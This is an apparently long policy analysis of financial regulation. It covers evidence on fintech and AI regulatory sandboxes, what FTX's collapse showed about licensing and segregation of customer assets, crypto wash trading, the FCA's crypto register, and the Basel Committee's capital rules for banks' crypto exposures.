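The best-known study of sandboxes, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), uses data on the money British financial technology companies raised between early 2014 and mid-2019. The FCA picked firms it thought promising, and such firms raise more money anyway, so simply comparing sandbox firms with the rest would have exaggerated the sandbox's effect.

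The economists dealt with this in two ways. First, they looked only at firms that the FCA eventually accepted. These firms entered in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019, so the later groups could serve as a comparison for the earlier ones. If average funding rises from 100 to 130 in a group that has just entered, and from 100 to 115 over the same months in a group still waiting, the estimated effect of the sandbox is 15, not 30. In the real data, firms raised 14 to 15 per cent more over the two years after entry than firms that had not yet entered.

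They then compared sandbox firms with firms that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location and the chief executive's gender. The result was almost the same, at 15.1 per cent, or roughly $700,000 per firm.

These methods account for differences between firms better than for timing. A start-up may apply to the sandbox when its product is nearly ready, which is also when it looks for investors. Cornelli and colleagues found no sign that the groups were diverging before entry, which makes timing a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. The effect was strongest in the first two quarters after entry, when most tests had barely finished. The economists think investors treated admission as a sign of quality.

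In *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) studied the same five groups and found no such gain. They matched 38 sandbox companies with 38 similar ones founded in the same year. The sandbox companies raised money in 17 per cent of quarters and the others in 13 per cent. But the sandbox companies had raised money slightly more often before they entered (20 per cent of quarters) than afterwards (16 per cent). Hellmann and colleagues concluded that the difference was due more to the FCA selecting stronger companies than to the sandbox improving them.

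However, the sample was small. Their main estimate of the change after entry is close to zero, but its margin of error runs from a fall of about eight percentage points to a rise of about six, so they could have missed a modest benefit. They also used a different statistical model, which they think may explain part of the disagreement. Together the two studies show fairly clearly that sandbox firms attracted more money than others, but not how much of the difference the sandbox caused.

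Hellmann and colleagues also looked for benefits outside the sandbox. About six months after a company entered, more start-ups appeared in its industry, and after a year more of them raised money. This is encouraging because a scheme that helps whole industries is easier to defend than one that helps a few chosen firms. But the evidence is thin because the researchers tested nine time periods for each of two outcomes, and with that many tests one or two would probably look significant by chance.

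### What happened to customers

The amount of money a firm raises is weak evidence of whether its customers were safe. Investors pay for expected growth, and a company can grow quickly by selling something harmful. FTX raised more than $1.8 billion from investors before it collapsed. Cornelli and colleagues said it was too early to judge the effects on consumers or financial stability. The published version of their study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also reports that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and obtained more patents. Survival is slightly more relevant to customers, since a failed firm may owe them money, but it does not show whether they got a fair deal.

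These figures also don't measure what the FCA learned. Measuring that would require a record of what it believed about a product before and after the trial, and of which rules or guidance it changed as a result.

The closest thing to a study of customers comes from Canada, where securities regulators used a sandbox to supervise crypto trading platforms. Sarro (2025), in *Sandbox Fictions*, found that the regulators reduced the most serious risk, that a platform's managers would steal or lose customers' assets, as happened at the Canadian exchange QuadrigaCX, which collapsed in 2019. They handled other risks less well, tending to act only when a risk resembled one they knew from ordinary share trading, or after it had hurt people badly enough to attract publicity.

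The Canadian sandbox also had no clear end. Each platform operated under its own waiver from the normal rules, and 19 were still doing so in early 2025, long after they had supposedly left the sandbox. The terms sometimes differed between platforms without any public explanation. Regulators tolerated stablecoin trading during 2023 and 2024, although they had said publicly that the waivers did not seem to allow it. Sarro's research is a close reading of one country's decisions and does not estimate how much money customers lost or kept. It shows how a temporary exception can become the permanent way of regulating an industry, while being less open than a rule.

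### Allen's case against sandboxes

Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, has criticised sandboxes since 2019. In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), she reviews their first ten years and argues that they weaken protections for the public in return for benefits that go mostly to the firms.

One of her objections is that admission looks like approval. Customers and investors may believe that the supervisor has checked the product and approves of it, and a rival outside the sandbox does not get this benefit. The fundraising research supports her, since Cornelli and colleagues treat the signal of quality as one of the ways the sandbox helped firms. Investors can assess that signal for themselves, but ordinary customers are less likely to know that a firm is in a sandbox because its product is untested.

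Allen also fears capture, in which a regulator comes to put the industry's interests ahead of the public's. This can happen without corruption. A case officer who spends six months helping a firm hears mostly the firm's view of its product and wants the test to succeed. Staff may also be slow to share bad news about a firm they have helped with other agencies. The concern is plausible, but Allen does not measure the effect directly, and bank examiners who work with the same bank for years face a similar temptation.

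Her strongest objection is that a supervisor who watches only sandbox firms gets a misleading picture of the market. Firms volunteer for a sandbox, so the supervisor sees neither those that already comply with the law nor those that insist the law does not cover them. In crypto, the second group included most of the large exchanges.

Sandboxes also take a lot of staff to serve few firms. The FCA admitted 118 firms in its first five rounds. When an international network of regulators tried to run joint tests across borders, it received 38 applications, and two firms reached live testing. Allen cites a 2019 report for the United Nations and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which found that almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had seriously underestimated the resources a sandbox would need. It also found that regulators could settle most of the questions without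 a live test, often more cheaply through a hub. In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau concluded that its own sandbox and no-action letters had been ineffective, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *How Regulatory Sandbox Programs Can Promote Technological Innovation and Consumer Welfare*.

Supporters answer that supervisors have to learn about new products somehow, and that a small trial is safer for this than the whole market. Knight and Mitchell, in *The Sandbox Paradox*, point to fast learning and the chance to correct course, although they share the worry about privileges for chosen firms. A change to a general rule applies to everyone at once and usually brings no extra monitoring, whereas a sandbox limits the number of customers and the length of the trial. Allen (2019) partly agrees in *Sandbox Boundaries*, accepting that weaker protection may be justifiable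 if it teaches regulators enough about new technology.

The dispute therefore depends on whether the relaxed rules add anything to the advice. The British data suggest that the advice matters more. Cornelli and colleagues found that firms benefited less if their chief executive had a background in financial law, as one would expect if the case officer's guidance was the valuable part. A hub can give that guidance to many more firms. A sandbox is worth its extra cost when the supervisor needs to learn something that only a test with real customers can show, such as whether people understand a warning on a screen.

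### From fintech sandboxes to AI

The FCA has reused its sandbox for AI more openly than any other large regulator. Its Supercharged Sandbox, announced in June 2025 with the chipmaker Nvidia, gives firms computing power and data for early experiments. AI Live Testing is for firms almost ready to use a system with customers. The FCA describes the two as complementary, and both mainly give firms technical help.

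The first group entered AI Live Testing in October 2025. It consisted of Gain Credit, Homeprotect, NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl, according to Financial Planning Today's *FCA selects more firms for AI live testing*. A second group of eight, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, began in April 2026. Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group, is in both groups, so the scheme has admitted 14 different firms. Advai, a specialist company, helps the firms check their systems.

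Jones (2026), in *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing*, lists what the second group is testing:

- support for people making investment decisions
- explanations of customers' credit scores
- detection of money laundering
- identity checks on customers

Some of the systems in the FCA's AI Live Testing scheme are AI agents. The tests run until the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, according to Neopay's *FCA announces second cohort for AI Live Testing* (2026). That will be about 17 months after the first group entered, and some of those firms will probably have replaced the models they tested. The FCA also promised a report on good and poor practice during 2026. For most firms, that report matters more than the scheme itself because they will never be admitted.

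This version suits financial firms' use of AI better than a copy of the 2016 sandbox would have. A start-up with a new payment service needed a licence before it could find out whether the service worked, whereas Barclays already has a licence and no rule forbids it to use AI. It may lack a reliable way to test a system that gives different answers to the same question, and Advai helps with that. Allen's main complaint also applies less to this scheme, because it relies more on support than on relief from rules. Her worries about endorsement and capture remain, particularly when the participants include some of the country's largest banks.

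Allen is sceptical of AI sandboxes partly because she doubts that generative AI is very useful. She cites errors from 2024, such as a model that miscounted the letters in "strawberry". These examples are a poor guide to the models that banks use in 2026. Her argument about skewed learning holds up better because it does not depend on how capable the technology is.

Hong Kong's banking supervisor, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, moved earlier than the FCA. It opened a sandbox for generative AI in August 2024 with Cyberport, a government-owned technology park that supplies the computing power. The first round covered 15 uses of AI at 10 banks, mostly in risk management, fraud detection and customer service. The second, announced in October 2025, covered 27 uses at 20 banks. The scheme is more a place for banks to test their systems with feedback from the supervisor than a trial with relaxed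 rules.

The EU's AI Act, which covers all industries, requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but in June 2026 the EU's governments gave final approval to postponing it to 2 August 2027. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) reports that only Spain had a sandbox in operation in August 2025, and that 16 countries had announced no plans for one. Spain's had taken in 12 high-risk systems. A company that follows the agreed sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is protected from fines under the Act, but it remains liable for harm to others.

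The delay is sensible if the alternative was 27 sandboxes without qualified staff. It also shows the drawback of ordering every country to open one, because a government can meet the deadline without having anything specific it wants to learn. A lender testing a credit model may also need its financial supervisor to take part, since the AI Act is not the only law that applies.

In the United States, the link between crypto and AI is clearest at the CFTC. When the agency opened its innovation hub, LabCFTC, in 2017, it named machine learning among the hub's subjects. LabCFTC became the Office of Technology Innovation in 2022. In March 2026 the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, announced an Innovation Task Force to develop rules for crypto, AI and prediction markets (Orrick, *CFTC chair announces formation of Innovation Task Force*, 2026). An advisory committee with members from crypto, traditional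 finance and technology discussed the same three subjects at its first meeting that August (Cooley, *CFTC's Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting*, 2026).

In August 2025 the SEC chose Szczepanik, the former head of FinHub, as its chief AI officer and leader of a new AI task force. Ho notes in *SEC Launches AI Task Force to Drive Innovation and Efficiency* that her work at FinHub was largely on crypto. But her new job covers the SEC's own use of AI, such as tools for its staff, not its use by brokers or fund managers, so her appointment is weak evidence that the SEC supervises AI as it supervised crypto.

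### Deciding before opening

A supervisor should start with a question that it needs a trial to answer. For an AI system that guides people through their pension choices, it could ask whether customers make more costly mistakes than those who phone a human adviser. "How can we support AI innovation?" is too vague to test. If the supervisor only wants to know which rules apply, a hub is enough. If the worry is that many firms' systems will sell the same shares at the same time, testing firms one at a time will not help much.

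The question then determines what data the firm should collect. For the pension system, the firm could assign customers at random to the software or to a human adviser and have independent experts grade the results without knowing which was which. If the system gives seriously harmful guidance once in 1,000 conversations, a trial of 500 conversations has about a 60 per cent chance of finding no such case. It would take about 3,000 conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. A small sandbox trial can reveal common faults, but a clean result is weak evidence that there are no rare ones, so the firm has to keep collecting the same data after the trial ends. It should also report when its supplier changes the model, because the earlier results may no longer apply.

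The firm should agree in advance that the supervisor may publish the findings, including the failures, with commercial secrets removed. Otherwise the findings will mainly help the firms that took part.

Stopping conditions are easiest to set before anyone has an interest in the outcome. The supervisor and the firm should agree what level of harm ends the trial, who can switch the system off and how the firm will compensate customers. Any relief from a rule needs an expiry date, by which the supervisor either changes the rule for everyone or ends the exception. Canada's crypto platforms show what can happen without an expiry date. The sandbox itself should also have to pass a test. A supervisor might close the sandbox and move its staff to a hub if two rounds of trials have led to no change in the supervisor's rules, guidance or examinations.

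## Licensing firms, and what the failure of FTX showed

A sandbox trial ends after some months, but a licence lets a supervisor inspect a firm, set conditions on it for as long as it operates and, in the worst case, close it. These powers matter most when the firm holds other people's assets, as crypto exchanges do. When the exchange FTX failed in November 2022, it owned some companies with strict licences and some without, so its customers' losses are a useful test of licensing.

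### What a licence makes a firm do

LedgerX, a small American exchange for crypto futures and options, belonged to FTX and survived its failure. The CFTC had licensed LedgerX in 2017, four years before FTX bought it. *Testimony of Chairman Rostin Behnam Before the U.S. Senate Committee on Agriculture* (2022) lists the company's main duties. LedgerX had to keep customers' cash and coins apart from its own, and hold enough capital to cover up to a year of expected running costs. An independent accountant had to audit its digital assets every year. LedgerX also had to stay separate from the rest of FTX, which limited a conflict of interest, since an owner may be tempted to use one company's customers to rescue another.

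Keeping customers' assets apart from the firm's own, known as segregation, makes the biggest difference when a firm fails. Suppose an exchange holds $100 for its customers and has $10 of its own, but owes lenders $30. If it has mixed the assets, customers and lenders share the $110 in proportion to their claims, which total $130, and the customers get about $85. If it has segregated them, the customers get their $100 and the lenders share the remaining $10.

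### How FTX lost its customers' money

Sam Bankman-Fried and two colleagues opened FTX's main exchange, FTX.com, in May 2019. Bankman-Fried also owned 90 per cent of Alameda Research, which traded crypto for its owners' profit. He claimed that customers had around $15 billion on FTX.com by the end of 2021. John Ray, an insolvency specialist who had worked on Enron, took over FTX on the day it filed for bankruptcy. In *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (2022), he wrote that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". Supervisors at FTX approved payments by replying to chat messages with emojis.

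Customers' money reached Alameda in two main ways. FTX had trouble opening bank accounts in its early years, so customers sent dollars to accounts Alameda controlled, and Alameda spent much of the money. Alameda could also borrow on the exchange. Other borrowers had to put up assets as security, which FTX's software sold automatically if they lost too much value. FTX secretly exempted Alameda from parts of this process, so Alameda's debt could keep growing. When lenders demanded repayment after the crypto crash of mid-2022, Alameda paid them with FTX customers' money. Alameda had also lent $1 billion to Bankman-Fried.

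FTX's accounts showed none of this. At the end of September 2022, FTX.com and its related companies reported assets of $2.26 billion and debts of $466 million. The accounts left out the coins that customers had deposited and FTX's duty to return them. Two accounting firms had each audited part of the group for 2021, but Ray could not find audited accounts for Alameda.

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth was in FTT, a token that FTX had created. FTT was poor security for a debt to FTX because it would be nearly worthless if FTX failed. Four days later the head of Binance, the largest crypto exchange, announced that Binance would sell its FTT. Customers withdrew about $6 billion in three days. An exchange that had kept all its customers' assets could have paid everyone, but FTX was about $8 billion short. It stopped withdrawals on 8 November and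 filed for bankruptcy on the 11th. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

### Four companies with the same owner

Bankman-Fried controlled all four companies in the table, but what their customers got back, and when, varied a great deal.

| Company | Supervisor | Protection of customers' assets | What customers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
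| FTX.com, run from the Bahamas | Securities Commission of the Bahamas, through a local subsidiary | FTX's terms promised not to lend customers' coins | Cash from February 2025, based on November 2022 prices |
| FTX Japan | Financial Services Agency | Cash in a trust account, coins in offline storage | Their own cash and coins, from 21 February 2023 |
| FTX EU | Cyprus Securities and Exchange Commission | EU investment rules on keeping customers' money separate | Some cash from the end of March 2023; a new owner was still returning money in 2025 |
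| LedgerX | CFTC | Segregation, with a yearly audit of digital assets | Nothing to recover, because their assets stayed in place |

FTX.com's customers recovered more than people expected in 2022, but less than the headlines suggested. Those with claims of up to $50,000 received about 119 per cent of their accounts' value on the day of the bankruptcy, and those with larger claims received instalments. A customer with one bitcoin had a claim of about $16,900 and got about $20,000, by which time a bitcoin cost around $95,000. No rule had kept customers' coins safe, and the estate could pay this much partly because some of FTX's investments, including a stake in the AI company Anthropic, happened to rise in value.

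The Bahamian supervisor's position was weak because the company that ran FTX.com was registered in Antigua. Its Bahamian subsidiary, which the supervisor froze on 10 November, provided services to that company and employed some of its executives.

Japan introduced registration for exchanges in 2017, after hackers took about $480 million from the Tokyo exchange Mt. Gox in 2014. It added stricter rules on storing coins in 2020, following the theft of about $530 million from Coincheck in 2018. *Technical Note on Regulation and Supervision of Fintech* (Cuervo, 2024), a review for the International Monetary Fund, describes how these rules worked at FTX Japan. The company had kept proper records and held more than enough to repay its customers. On 10 November its supervisor ordered it to keep its assets in Japan and suspend all business except returning what it owed customers.

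Customers still waited about three and a half months. FTX Japan's computer systems depended on the rest of the group, so trading had stopped everywhere at once. Lawyers also had to establish that the customers' assets were not part of the American bankruptcy. They did so by about 1 December, but the technical work lasted until February, when the company began returning money through Liquid, an older Japanese platform in the group (FTX Japan (2023)). It was still the first FTX company to reopen withdrawals. An estimated one million creditors elsewhere were still waiting for their money, according to Blockworks' *FTX Japan Becomes First in Group To Resume Withdrawals*.

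Japan's financial regulator has since told exchanges that they must be able to return customers' assets whatever happens to their overseas affiliates. But Cuervo thinks the regulator's strict rules are part of the reason crypto trading in Japan declined after the hacks.

FTX EU held about $47.9 million of customers' cash when the group failed, according to Ray. It still took much longer than FTX Japan to return everything, so keeping customers' money separate did not by itself guarantee that they could get it back quickly.

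LedgerX fared best of the four, and Behnam told the Senate, "This is regulation working." He pointed out that LedgerX had more cash than all of FTX's bankrupt companies combined ($303 million against $170 million, by Ray's figures). But about $250 million of LedgerX's cash came from FTX, to support an application to the CFTC, so the comparison makes the ordinary capital rules look stronger than they were. The better evidence is that LedgerX's customers lost nothing. The CFTC also did not have to rely on FTX's word, because it was in almost daily contact with the outside companies that held LedgerX's cash and coins.

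### Warnings, and licences as advertising

Two authorities warned the public about FTX that summer, for reasons unrelated to Alameda. In August 2022 the deposit insurer, the FDIC, ordered FTX to stop misleading people about some of its crypto products (Charltons Quantum). FTX had suggested that deposit insurance protected its customers. In mid-September Britain's FCA announced that FTX was not authorised and was "targeting people in the UK". Customers would have no access to the ombudsman or to Britain's compensation scheme (Mondo Visione, *FTX Is Not Authorised Or Registered By The UK Financial Conduct Authority*, 2022).

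FTX responded to the FCA's warning by saying that a scammer was impersonating it (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2022), in *The U.K.'s top financial regulator warned consumers against using FTX*). A careful reader of the warning would have avoided FTX, but it was about FTX's lack of permission to operate in the UK, not its solvency. The FCA issued similar notices about many firms, and FTX could point to the licence it had obtained in Cyprus earlier that year (Shome (2022), in *FCA Says FTX Operating in the UK Without Approval*).

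FTX advertised its licences and presented itself as an exchange that welcomed regulation. Its most ambitious project was LedgerX's application to let ordinary customers trade crypto futures with borrowed money, without a broker. Bankman-Fried met CFTC officials more than ten times in 14 months about FTX's plans, which Behnam said the company pursued "doggedly" (NBC San Diego). When Bankman-Fried defended the application before Congress in May 2022, he presented the automatic sale of borrowers' assets as a safeguard, although Alameda was secretly exempt from such sales at FTX.com. CFTC staff could not have discovered the exemption, because they had no authority to examine FTX.com. Ray noted that after the bankruptcy Bankman-Fried told a reporter that regulators "make everything worse".

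Professional investors missed the problem too. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan wrote off its whole $95 million investment in FTX. The loss was less than 0.05 per cent of the fund's assets, so the fund had little reason to investigate as thoroughly as a supervisor would. Kristin Johnson, then a CFTC commissioner, discussed the case in *Keynote Address of Commissioner Kristin Johnson at UC Berkeley Law* (Johnson, 2023) and urged investment funds to return to basic questions about who controls a company and how it manages risk.

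### Fake trades on 29 exchanges

FTX is only one case. *Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong, Li and colleagues, 2021) compares the honesty of exchanges with and without a licence by measuring wash trades, in which the same party is both buyer and seller. These trades make an exchange look busier than it is, which attracts customers. The study covered 29 exchanges between July and November 2019 and counted an exchange as regulated if it had New York's BitLicense.

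They used three statistical checks. The first uses Benford's law, under which about 30 per cent of the numbers in many large data sets begin with the digit 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. Invented numbers often break this pattern. The second relies on people's habit of trading round amounts, which software that generates fake trades usually doesn't imitate. The third tests whether very large trades are about as common as in other financial markets.

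The regulated exchanges showed the expected patterns. The better-known unregulated exchanges failed more than 20 per cent of the tests, and the more obscure ones failed more than 60 per cent.

Cong and colleagues estimated how much trading was fake by using the regulated exchanges as a benchmark. In a simplified example, regulated exchanges have three unrounded trades for every round one, so an unregulated exchange with 100 round trades should have about 300 unrounded ones. If it reports 1,000, the extra 700 are classed as fake, which is 64 per cent of its 1,100 trades. In the real data, the estimated fake share on unregulated exchanges averaged 77.5 per cent of reported volume. Exchanges had a strong incentive to fake trades, because one that faked 70 per cent of its volume could climb 46 places in a popular ranking.

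A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the licence may not have caused it. An exchange that planned to fake its trades had little reason to apply for a BitLicense, so the gap may mostly reflect which exchanges chose to apply. The benchmark is also narrow, because by mid-2020 the state had licensed just six companies to run exchanges, one of them only for futures and options. Another of the six, Coinbase, later paid a fine for wash trading that had taken place several years earlier.

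The licence helped customers find honest exchanges, and it may not matter to them whether it made those exchanges honest or picked out ones that already were. It matters a lot to a supervisor, because if licensing mainly picks out honest firms, the dishonest ones carry on elsewhere. In 2019, less than 1 per cent of crypto trading took place on regulated exchanges. Honest trading figures also don't prove that an exchange still has its customers' money, which was the problem at FTX.

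### Who got onto the FCA's register

The FCA's crypto register shows what happens when a supervisor applies a demanding entry test to a whole industry. The FCA's *Feedback on good and poor quality applications* gives the outcome of the 351 applications it had dealt with between January 2020 and 1 February 2025:

| Outcome | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 50 | 14% |
| Withdrawn by the applicant | 244 | 69% |
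| Rejected as incomplete or too poor to assess | 44 | 13% |
| Refused after assessment | 13 | 4% |

The FCA formally refused very few firms. Most withdrew their applications, presumably often because they expected a refusal. To register, a firm had to meet standards for preventing money laundering. For example, it had to show that it could spot suspicious transfers and that the person responsible for reporting them was competent. The FCA also asked how the firm kept customers' assets apart from its own, but registration did not entitle customers to compensation if the firm failed.

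A success rate of 14 per cent could mean that the FCA kept out many bad firms, or that it explained its requirements badly. There is some evidence for the second view. The FCA published detailed feedback only after three years and more than 300 applications, and the law firm Slaughter and May thought many would consider it overdue. In the year to April 2026 the FCA approved 13 firms and rejected one, according to City AM's *Cryptoasset approvals surge as FCA softens stance*. The FCA may have become more lenient, as the headline suggests. But applications also fell from 27 to 22, and the lawyer who obtained the figures thinks weak firms may have stopped applying because they now know what the FCA expects. We can't tell which explanation is right from these figures alone, because they don't show whether customers of registered firms lost less money than customers of other firms.

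The register could also mislead people. In the register's first years, the FCA let firms awaiting a decision continue trading under a temporary registration, and 106 had received one by June 2022 (FCA's *Information on registration applications under 5MLD for the use of cryptoassets* (2022)). The FCA warned that it had not yet checked whether these firms were fit and proper (Hamblin's *AML crypto-asset registration takes another step in the UK* (2021)), but a customer who saw only the word "registered" would not have known that. Fuller licensing begins on 25 October 2027, when seven crypto activities come under the FCA's main regime (Travers Smith's *Come one, come all* (2026)).

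### Fraud, or a gap in supervision?

Some people in the crypto industry argue that FTX has little to teach about regulation. Taking customers' money is illegal everywhere, and prosecutors convicted Bankman-Fried under ordinary fraud law. He deceived his auditors, investors and many of his own executives, so they say he would have deceived a supervisor too. Licensing has also failed to stop similar frauds. MF Global, a licensed American futures broker, misused customers' money before it collapsed in 2011. The owner of Peregrine Financial, another licensed broker, forged bank statements for almost twenty years until 2012.

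Behnam disagreed, arguing that prosecution comes too late for the victims. He wanted Congress to require every platform serving ordinary customers to obtain a federal licence, with segregated customer funds, audits and a ban on exchanges trading against their own customers. He thought a bill Bankman-Fried supported could have prevented the collapse (Blockworks' *SBF-Backed Crypto Bill Could Have Prevented FTX Catastrophe, CFTC Chair Says*). This probably claims too much, because FTX.com, where most of the money disappeared, did not accept American users. An American licence for the group's US exchange would not necessarily have let anyone examine FTX.com or Alameda.

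Comparing FTX's companies supports Behnam's broader argument. Bankman-Fried controlled them all, yet customers' assets survived at LedgerX and FTX Japan, where strict rules applied and supervisors could check compliance. However, FTX had bought both businesses recently, and they held far less than FTX.com, so he also had less opportunity to take their customers' assets and less to gain from it.

A supervisor of the whole group would have had a good chance of finding the shortfall in customer funds. It could have compared what FTX owed its customers with the coins at FTX's blockchain addresses and the dollars in its bank accounts, and then asked why Alameda's debts were so large. Ray found that FTX did not reconcile its records with the blockchain every day. The supervisor's comparison works only if it gets the bank balances directly from the bank, as the futures industry's self-regulatory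 body began doing after Peregrine's forgeries.

Group supervision is an old answer to this problem. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International collapsed in 1991 after dividing its business between countries so that no authority saw all of it. Bank supervisors then agreed that one authority should oversee an international bank's worldwide business. Crypto had no equivalent in 2022. If one authority had overseen the whole FTX group, Bankman-Fried would have found his fraud much harder to hide.

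### What this means for AI in finance

Johnson is one of the few officials who discussed crypto failures and AI together. In *Commissioner Kristin Johnson's Keynote Address at the University of Chicago Law School* (Johnson, 2025), she recommended segregation of customer assets and better governance for crypto. For AI, she worried most about cyberattacks and about firms' dependence on a few outside suppliers, which may lack the controls required of licensed firms. She also wanted regulators to keep talking to firms and to coordinate with each other. She did not propose licensing AI tools, so her speeches do not show that supervisors carried licensing over from crypto to AI.

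Her concern about suppliers nevertheless resembles the problem at FTX Japan, which followed its own rules but could not operate without systems that another company ran. Suppose a licensed British insurer handles claims with a model run by its parent's technology company abroad. The insurer may have the right policies, but it cannot pay claims if the parent switches the model off, and it may not be able to find out why the model rejected someone. Its supervisor should ask for a copy of the decision records and a test in which staff handle claims without the model. The FCA already refuses to register crypto firms that rely solely on group policies without showing how these apply to them, and the same principle would work here. Whether anyone should supervise the developers of general-purpose models is a separate question.

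Customers could not rely on FTX's promises about their coins unless someone checked them, and FTX's audits did not cover Alameda. The Bank of England's survey found that most financial firms likewise rely mainly on suppliers' own assurances about outside AI systems. Even an honest supplier tests its model for general use, not with the customer data and permissions that a particular bank gives it. The bank should test the complete system on its own cases, and examiners should look at the raw results as well as the summary.

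A bank that lets an AI agent trade or make payments can also segregate customers' assets, keeping them in accounts that the agent cannot draw on without approval from a separate system. This protects customers whether the agent makes a mistake, follows a criminal's instructions or does something nobody foresaw.

People also tend to assume that a licence covers more than it does. In research published by the FCA (2026), 26 per cent of people who did not own crypto said they would be more likely to invest if the market were regulated. Similarly, a bank's licence shows that a supervisor oversees the bank, but not that anyone has approved its chatbot. Customers who assume otherwise may follow the chatbot's advice more readily than they should. A bank could reduce this risk by telling customers plainly at the start of a conversation what the chatbot can get wrong and how to reach a person.

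A licence can also become out of date when a firm changes its business or its owner. In her last speech as a commissioner, in September 2025, Johnson said that LedgerX had survived partly because of conditions the CFTC had attached to its licence, and that the agency was increasingly granting licences without such conditions. She also described firms that applied to offer traditional products, then quickly switched to prediction markets or put their new licence up for sale. She called this "rent or buy my license" (Brookings Institution's *The Future of Financial Services Regulation* (2025)). In 2023 she had asked Congress to give the CFTC at least a chance to discuss a sale before a buyer takes control of a licensed firm, as FTX had done with LedgerX.

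An investment adviser could change just as much without being sold, by replacing most of its human advisers with AI agents. Its licence would still rest on the supervisor's judgement of people who no longer give the advice. A licence condition could require the firm to notify the supervisor before such a change and to show how it has tested the agents. This would be a small burden and would let the supervisor reassess the firm.

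## Limiting banks' exposure and dependence

Supervisors license crypto companies to keep them honest and solvent. Bank supervisors also tried to make sure that no bank would lose much money when some of these companies failed anyway. This approach, called containment, lets people speculate on crypto at their own risk but keeps the losses away from bank deposits and the payment system. Its main international instrument is a capital standard from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and bank supervisors from the main financial centres agree on minimum rules for banks.

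### What $50 million of bitcoin costs a bank

A bank's capital is the money, mostly its shareholders', that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The minimum depends on the bank's assets, each multiplied by a risk weight, a percentage that reflects how risky the asset is. An ordinary company loan typically has a risk weight of 100 per cent, so a $50 million loan counts as $50 million of risk-weighted assets. At the minimum of 8 per cent, it requires $4 million of capital.

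The Basel Committee's *Prudential treatment of cryptoasset exposures* (2022), published a month after FTX failed, sets a risk weight of 1,250 per cent for the riskiest crypto-assets. A bank that holds $50 million of bitcoin therefore has $625 million of risk-weighted assets (50 × 12.5). It needs capital equal to 8 per cent of that, which is $50 million, the full value of the bitcoin. Even if the bitcoin became worthless, the bank's shareholders would bear the whole loss.

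Banks need more than 8 per cent, because the Basel rules add a buffer of 2.5 percentage points. At 10.5 per cent, the same bitcoin requires about $66 million of capital, which is more than the bank could lose on it. Caixin Global's *Singapore delays adoption of global standard on bank crypto exposure* (2025) reports that firms commenting on Singapore's plans to adopt the standard called it excessively conservative. The firms have a point about the arithmetic, although few banks need to own bitcoin.

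A bank can reduce the requirement by hedging, for example by selling bitcoin futures, which gain when the price falls. The Committee allows this for crypto-assets that have a regulated futures market or fund, an average market value of at least $10 billion and plenty of trading. Bitcoin should easily qualify. The bank may then subtract 65 per cent of the smaller position from the larger. If it owns $50 million of bitcoin and has sold $40 million of futures, its net position is $24 million (50 − 0.65 × 40), and it needs $24 million of capital at the 8 per cent minimum. If the token does not qualify, the bank needs $50 million despite the hedge.

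The standard also limits a bank's total holdings of the riskier crypto-assets, which should generally stay below 1 per cent of the bank's core (Tier 1) capital and must not exceed 2 per cent. For a bank with $10 billion of core capital, these thresholds are $100 million and $200 million. If the bank holds $150 million, it loses the benefit of hedging on the $50 million above the first threshold. If it holds $210 million, it loses that benefit on the full $210 million.

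Banks generally need no such capital for coins they hold for customers and keep separate from their own assets. The Committee also dropped a plan to require a supervisor's approval for how banks classified each token. Banks only have to notify the supervisor, which can overrule them. The American agencies were stricter at the time, since the OCC still required banks to get its non-objection before starting crypto activities.

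### Treasury bills on an open ledger

The 1,250 per cent weight does not apply to every crypto-asset. Banks can usually apply the ordinary weight to a bond or fund that uses a distributed ledger only to record who owns it, and a well-backed stablecoin from a supervised issuer can also be exempt. But the Committee decided that "permissionless" ledgers, which anyone can join, pose risks that banks cannot sufficiently reduce, so assets on those ledgers go into the riskier group.

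Ledger Insights' *Singapore delays bank crypto rules. Is Basel permissionless DLT position untenable?* gives the example of a money market fund from a large asset manager such as BlackRock. If the fund issues its shares as tokens on a permissionless ledger, they get the same risk weight as bitcoin, even if the fund holds only US Treasury bills. A bank might need almost no capital to hold $50 million of the fund's ordinary shares, but it would need $50 million of capital to hold the same amount as tokens on a permissionless ledger.

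This is hard to reconcile with technology neutrality. The Committee's reason was that an open ledger has no operator who can correct a mistake or answer a supervisor's questions. But a fault in the ledger is unlikely to make a fund of Treasury bills worthless. The standard already contains a milder remedy, an extra capital charge that authorities can raise from zero if they find weaknesses in a ledger. Applying that charge to open ledgers too would keep the ledger's risk separate from the fund's.

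### Who adopted the standard

The Committee's decisions have no legal force until its members write them into their own rules. The Basel Committee's *Cryptoasset standard amendments* (2024) records that the members first agreed to do this by 1 January 2025, then moved the date to 1 January 2026. Hong Kong was one of the few major jurisdictions to keep to the new date, according to Ledger Insights' *Hong Kong finalizes Basel crypto rules for banks*. But in their guidance, Hong Kong's authorities are more favourable to some stablecoins and open ledgers than the Committee is.

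Singapore postponed adoption of the standard until at least January 2027, largely because of the dispute over open ledgers. According to Kaiko, a crypto data company, the EU has applied temporary rules since 9 July 2024 that give bitcoin the 1,250 per cent risk weight and limit a bank's holdings to 1 per cent of its core capital. The United States has not adopted the standard. The Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman called it "not very realistic" in October 2025, and the Bank of England decided not to apply it in its current form (CoinDesk, 2025).

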